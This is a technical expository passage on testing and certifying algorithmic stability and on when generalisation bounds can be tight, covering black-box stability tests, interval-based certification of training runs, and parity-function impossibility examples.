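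Fresh data are usually scarce, so people retrain on subsets of the data they have. These subsets overlap, so the resulting models vary less than models trained on independent samples would. In the earlier example of the mean of n numbers, if two random subsets each hold 90% of the data, their means have a correlation of 0.9. The expected squared difference between them is then only a tenth of what two independent samples of the same size would give. Training on a thousand such subsets makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this underestimate.

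For the mean, multiplying by ten would correct for the overlap, but the right correction depends on the algorithm. Suppose an algorithm returns one model if more than half of its training labels are positive and a completely different model otherwise. If 5,050 of 10,000 labels are positive, only about one in 700 of the 90% subsets loses the positive majority, so the algorithm looks almost perfectly stable. But if positive and negative labels are equally common in the distribution, a fresh sample would produce the other model about half the time.

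Disjoint subsets avoid the problem, and Johnson and Zhang used them to measure instability. But each training set is then much smaller, and an algorithm may be more or less variable on 4,000 images than on 50,000.

### Black-box tests of stability

Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, asked whether any procedure can certify stability from limited data without assumptions about the algorithm or the distribution. They call an algorithm (ε, δ)-stable, for a given distribution and sample size n, if

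P(|fₙ(x) − fₙ₋₁(x)| > ε) ≤ δ.

Here fₙ is the model trained on n random examples, fₙ₋₁ is the model trained with the same seed on all but the last example, and x is a new input. Soloff and colleagues use the same name for a condition that must hold for every training set, whereas this one allows bad training sets if they are rare enough. Kim and Barber did not use uniform stability because it covers all possible data sets, which makes it unsuitable as a target for statistical inference.

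A test either certifies the algorithm as stable or doesn't. It is valid at level α if its probability of certifying an algorithm that is not (ε, δ)-stable is at most α, whatever the algorithm and the distribution. Its power is the probability that it certifies a stable algorithm. A black-box test can run the algorithm on any data sets, including invented ones, and choose each one based on earlier results, but it can't inspect the algorithm's code.

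One valid test splits the labelled data into disjoint sets of n examples. For each set, it trains with and without the last example and checks whether the prediction at a new input changes by more than ε. With δ = α = 0.05, it needs 59 sets with no such change, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. For n = 10,000, this means 590,000 labelled examples and 118 training runs.

Hardly any other test can do better. Let N be the number of labelled examples, and δ* the true probability that the prediction changes by more than ε. If there are infinitely many possible label values, as in regression, the power of every valid black-box test is at most

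α((1 − δ*)/(1 − δ))^(N/n).

Kim and Barber proved this for tests with unlimited computation. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, added a second limit with the same formula, except that N is replaced by B, the total number of examples the test feeds to the algorithm over all its runs. The table gives the limit for δ = 0.05, α = 0.05 and n = 10,000.

| Labelled examples | Limit on power, δ* = 0 | Limit on power, δ* = 0.01 |
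|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| 100,000 | 0.084 | 0.076 |
| 300,000 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 580,000 | 0.98 | 0.55 |

With one training set's worth of data, the best possible test certifies a perfectly stable algorithm 5.3% of the time, only slightly more often than a test that ignores the data and certifies at random 5% of the time.

The proof compares a stable algorithm with an altered version that behaves the same unless a particular label value y appears in the training data. If y does appear, the altered version makes very different predictions from n examples than from n − 1. If the distribution is also changed slightly, so that y appears in just over 5% of samples of size n, the altered version is no longer (ε, 0.05)-stable, and a valid test certifies it at most 5% of the time. But the test has only a single sample of size n, which lacks y about 95% of the time. When y is missing,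 the test cannot distinguish the altered version from the original, so it certifies the original at most 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%, of the time. The test could also try label values that are not in its data, but there are infinitely many, so there is always some y that it is very unlikely to try.

The argument for the compute limit uses an altered algorithm that misbehaves on just over 5% of random seeds. A test with few training runs will probably miss those seeds. Luo and Barber prove nearly the same limit for deterministic algorithms, provided that no single example is too common.

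The bound also covers the tests Kim and Barber describe that retrain on bootstrap samples (random draws from the data with replacement) or on data simulated from an estimated distribution. These tests can make any number of comparisons from a single data set, but one that often certifies stability this way must certify some unstable algorithm too often.

If labels can take only finitely many values, the test can try them all, and the limit from labelled data disappears once B reaches the number of possible values. With ten classes, this happens immediately. A similar limit for inputs remains, and the number of possible CIFAR-10 images has about 7,400 digits. This limit is weaker because unlabelled examples count towards N, but whether any test can take advantage of that is an open question. Luo and Barber conclude that with limited data, exhaustive search is essentially the only method that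 works for every algorithm when certifying stability.

### What knowledge of the algorithm adds

These limits don't apply to someone who can analyse the algorithm. A nearest-neighbour method predicts the label at x from the k closest training examples. Removing a random training example can change the prediction only if that example is one of the k, which happens with probability k/n. With k = 5 and n = 10,000, the method is (0, 0.0005)-stable for every distribution without ties, and one can prove this without data. A black-box test would need about 6,000 independent training sets to certify that level reliably, even for an algorithm whose predictions never changed.

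Subbagging and regression with a quadratic penalty are also stable by construction. For minimum-norm ReLU networks, El Harzli and colleagues derive stability from conditions on the network's layers. They point out that stability also bounds the variance of the trained network's output, but this bound goes to zero only if the change ε from replacing one training example shrinks faster than 1/√n. This follows from the Efron–Stein inequality, which allows a variance of order nε² from n changes of size ε.

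Luo and Barber suggest two ways to relax the problem. One is to study algorithms that are only partly black boxes, such as a simple regression on features built by a complicated method. The other is to test a weaker property, stability conditional on the available data set.

### Certifying the training run

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, also start from the data set in hand, but they use full knowledge of the training procedure. For the observed training set S, they certify an upper limit on

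s(S) = maxᵢ E_z sup_z′ [ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(Sⁱ), z)],

where z′ replaces example i. The training set is fixed, the replacement is the worst possible, and only the test example z is averaged over the data distribution. (A stricter version takes the worst z as well.) The random seed is also fixed.

Abstract Gradient Training computes the limit by following an interval for each weight instead of a single value. At every step, the intervals contain all the weights that training could have reached if up to k of the examples had been replaced with arbitrary ones. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input is 2, their product lies between 1.8 and 2.2. Applying the same arithmetic through the whole network gives an interval for the loss on any example, and the loss can change by at most the width of that interval.

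Gradient clipping, which caps the size of each example's gradient, helps keep the intervals small. With 500 training examples in a single batch, a learning rate of 0.05 and gradients clipped at 0.1, replacing one example directly shifts each step by at most 0.00002, and 100 steps by at most 0.002 in total. The replacement also has an indirect effect, because the slightly different weights can change the gradients of the other 499 examples. The intervals have to cover every possible change of this kind, so they widen with longer training and deeper networks.

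The expected gap is at most the average of s(S) over all training sets, but the observed set might be an unusually insensitive one. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker therefore also take nearby data sets into account, using an idea from differential privacy. They define

B(S) = max_S* s(S*) e^(−βd(S, S*)),

where d(S, S*) is the number of examples in which the two data sets differ. (B is no longer a compute budget.) Replacing one example changes ln B(S) by at most β, so by McDiarmid's inequality ln B(S) is unlikely to be far below its mean. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S, it follows that

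E[gap] ≤ B(S) exp(β√(n ln(1/δ)/2) + nβ²/8).

With the default β = 1/√n, the exponential factor is about 3.9 at 95% confidence. If s were at most C/n for every data set, the bound would be 3.9C/n. If s can grow as C(k + 1)/n at distance k, the bound is about 33C/n for n = 500, and the factor multiplying C/n grows like √n.

The left-hand side is still an average over training sets. The 95% confidence level accounts for the chance that the observed set gives a misleading certificate, and even a correct certificate does not limit the gap of a single trained model. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker sketch a bound on that gap, which they call considerably looser. At n = 500, the bound is about 56 times the largest change in loss from replacing the entire training set, plus a sampling term.

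Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker tested the method on synthetic data in the plane and on three tasks: odd against even digits in MNIST, animals against vehicles in ImageNet, and hate speech on Twitter. For these three tasks, the networks had 16 units per hidden layer in most runs. The ImageNet network took the output of a fixed ResNet-18 as input, and the Twitter network took the output of fixed language models with one to two billion parameters. Most experiments used 500 training examples. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker report bounds orders of magnitude tighter than other bounds that are guaranteed to hold. With 100 values of k and 100 training steps, the computation took between 2.0 and 3.5 seconds. On the synthetic data, Kuzborskij and Lampert's bound, with its constants estimated numerically, repeatedly fell below the true gap.

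Estimating the average over z requires labelled validation examples, and their number limits how small the bound can be. With 1,000 validation examples, 100 values of k and the default β, sampling error adds about 0.075M to the bound even if the certified change in loss is zero, where M is the certified range of the loss over all possible training sets. The same examples could instead give a direct estimate of the trained model's test risk, to within 0.039M at 95% confidence. The certificate is therefore worse than a held-out test for judging one model. It is more useful for studying the training procedure, because it shows how sensitive the result is to the data.

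### When a bound can be close to the test risk

A valid bound may be far above the true test risk. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* asks when it can be close. It calls a class of models estimable with accuracy ε if there is some function E of the trained model and its training set such that

|E(A(S), S) − R(A(S))| < ε

with high probability, where R is the test risk. This must hold for every algorithm that returns models from the class and for every distribution that some model in the class labels perfectly. An accurate estimator gives a tight bound, E + ε, and a tight bound is itself an accurate estimator.

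If the class has VC dimension d and there are at most d/2 training examples, no estimator can have an accuracy much better than 1/8. This failure affects at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution.

Suppose a valid bound on test risk depends only on the model and the training set, and an algorithm returns the model with the smallest bound among those with no training errors. If there are too few examples for any algorithm to learn reliably, this algorithm often has a high test risk, so its bound must be high as well. The true labelling also has no training errors, so its bound is at least as high. An algorithm that happens to return the true labelling therefore has a large bound even though its test risk is zero.

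Bounds can be tighter if they take the algorithm into account, and for a constant algorithm the training risk is a good estimate of the true risk. But *Fantastic Generalization Measures* also proves that if an algorithm learns certain subsets of a rich class, no bound for it is tight for every distribution.

### A bias that the training set cannot check

The paper's main example uses parity functions. A parity function returns 1 if an odd number of the bits in a fixed subset of its input are 1. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs.

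Suppose the inputs are strings of 11 random bits, the true labelling is a parity function chosen at random, and exactly two parity functions fit the 10 training examples, one that uses the first bit and one that doesn't. The algorithm has a bias towards simplicity, so it returns the one that doesn't. This function has zero training risk. Its test risk is zero if it is the true labelling and 1/2 if it isn't, and the two cases are equally likely given the training set. Any estimate of the test risk is off by at least 1/4 in at least one of the two cases, and therefore at least half the time.

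With 11 possible labels instead of two, the corresponding functions disagree on 10/11 of all inputs, so the unavoidable error rises to about 0.45.

The algorithm's variability across samples would show whether the true function ignores the first bit. If it does, every sample of this kind leads to the same model. If it doesn't, the returned model is equally likely to be any of 1,024 functions, depending on the sample. If the bias is wrong, training on a second independent sample would almost certainly reveal it, but the first sample alone cannot.

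### Conditional variance of the test risk

In *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) look for conditions on the algorithm and on a specific collection of distributions. They draw a distribution at random from the collection, and then a training set S from that distribution. The algorithm is estimable on average if some function of S is within ε of the test risk with probability at least 1 − δ over both draws.

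Two of their theorems rule this out for algorithms that strongly prefer some set F of models, meaning they return a member of F whenever one fits the training data. The first applies to any class with a large enough VC dimension d, when there are at most √d/10 examples. For some F and some collection of distributions, every estimator is off by at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/6. The limit on sample size is severe, since d = 1,000,000 allows only 100 examples. The case of between √d and d examples is still open.

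In the second theorem, F contains roughly 2ⁿ functions, any two of which disagree on about half of all inputs. Every estimator is then off by nearly 1/4 with probability at least 0.16. Each wrong function in F fits n random examples with probability about 2⁻ⁿ, so on average about one of them fits as well as the true function.

In the other direction, Gastpar and colleagues prove that a tight bound exists if the algorithm's loss is stable enough when several training examples are removed. The reason is the same as for the random-subset bound, except that a stability guarantee replaces the measured disagreement.

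They also relate tight bounds to the conditional variance of the test risk. Momeni Hamaneh and colleagues summarise the result as an equivalence: a tight bound exists if and only if the variance of the test risk R, given S, is small. A few lines show why. The best estimate of R from S, in mean square, is the conditional mean E[R | S], and its mean squared error is

v = E[Var(R | S)].

If v is small, R is usually close to this estimate, because by Chebyshev's inequality the two differ by more than t with probability at most v/t². Conversely, if some estimator is within ε of R with probability 1 − δ, then v is at most ε² + δ, because R lies between 0 and 1. In the parity example, given S, R is equally likely to be 0 or 1/2, so its conditional variance is 1/16.

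This conditional variance measures the uncertainty about R that remains once S is known. It differs from the algorithm's variability and from the variance of its output distribution. For a deterministic algorithm and a single known distribution, S determines R, so the conditional variance is zero however much the model changes from one sample to the next. With several possible distributions, uncertainty can remain because we don't know which one produced S. If the algorithm is random and the bound doesn't use the seed, the seed adds to this uncertainty.

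Calculating v requires knowing the possible distributions and how likely each one is. The criterion that one can estimate R from S when S leaves little doubt about R is also close to a restatement of the question. In their November 2025 slides, Gastpar and colleagues still list as an open question whether a single quantity is both necessary and sufficient for a tight bound.

### Is low variability necessary?

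A tight bound on test risk does not require low variability. Suppose that the labels are fair coin flips, unrelated to the inputs. Every classifier then has a test risk of 1/2, so anyone who knows how the labels are generated has an exact bound. This holds even for an algorithm that memorises its training labels and uses the sample to determine its predictions on all other inputs, although that algorithm can return a completely different model for each sample and has a generalisation gap of 1/2.

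The expected gap equals the average stability, so a small expected gap requires a small average stability. The model itself can still vary a lot, as in the example of the mean with added noise.

Low variability under the true distribution is also not enough for a tight bound. When the true parity function ignores the first bit, the algorithm above returns the same correct model for every sample of the kind described, but its training set is equally compatible with a distribution under which it fails. A tight bound from the training set alone requires stability under nearly every distribution that could plausibly have produced the data. Uniform stability meets this requirement by covering all data sets, and a narrower guarantee requires some prior knowledge of the distribution.

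Held-out data avoid the problem. In the parity example, ten fresh labelled inputs would expose the wrong function with probability 1,023/1,024. *Fantastic Generalization Measures* excludes held-out data from its theorems on the grounds that a validation set measures performance after the fact and gives little insight into why an algorithm generalises.
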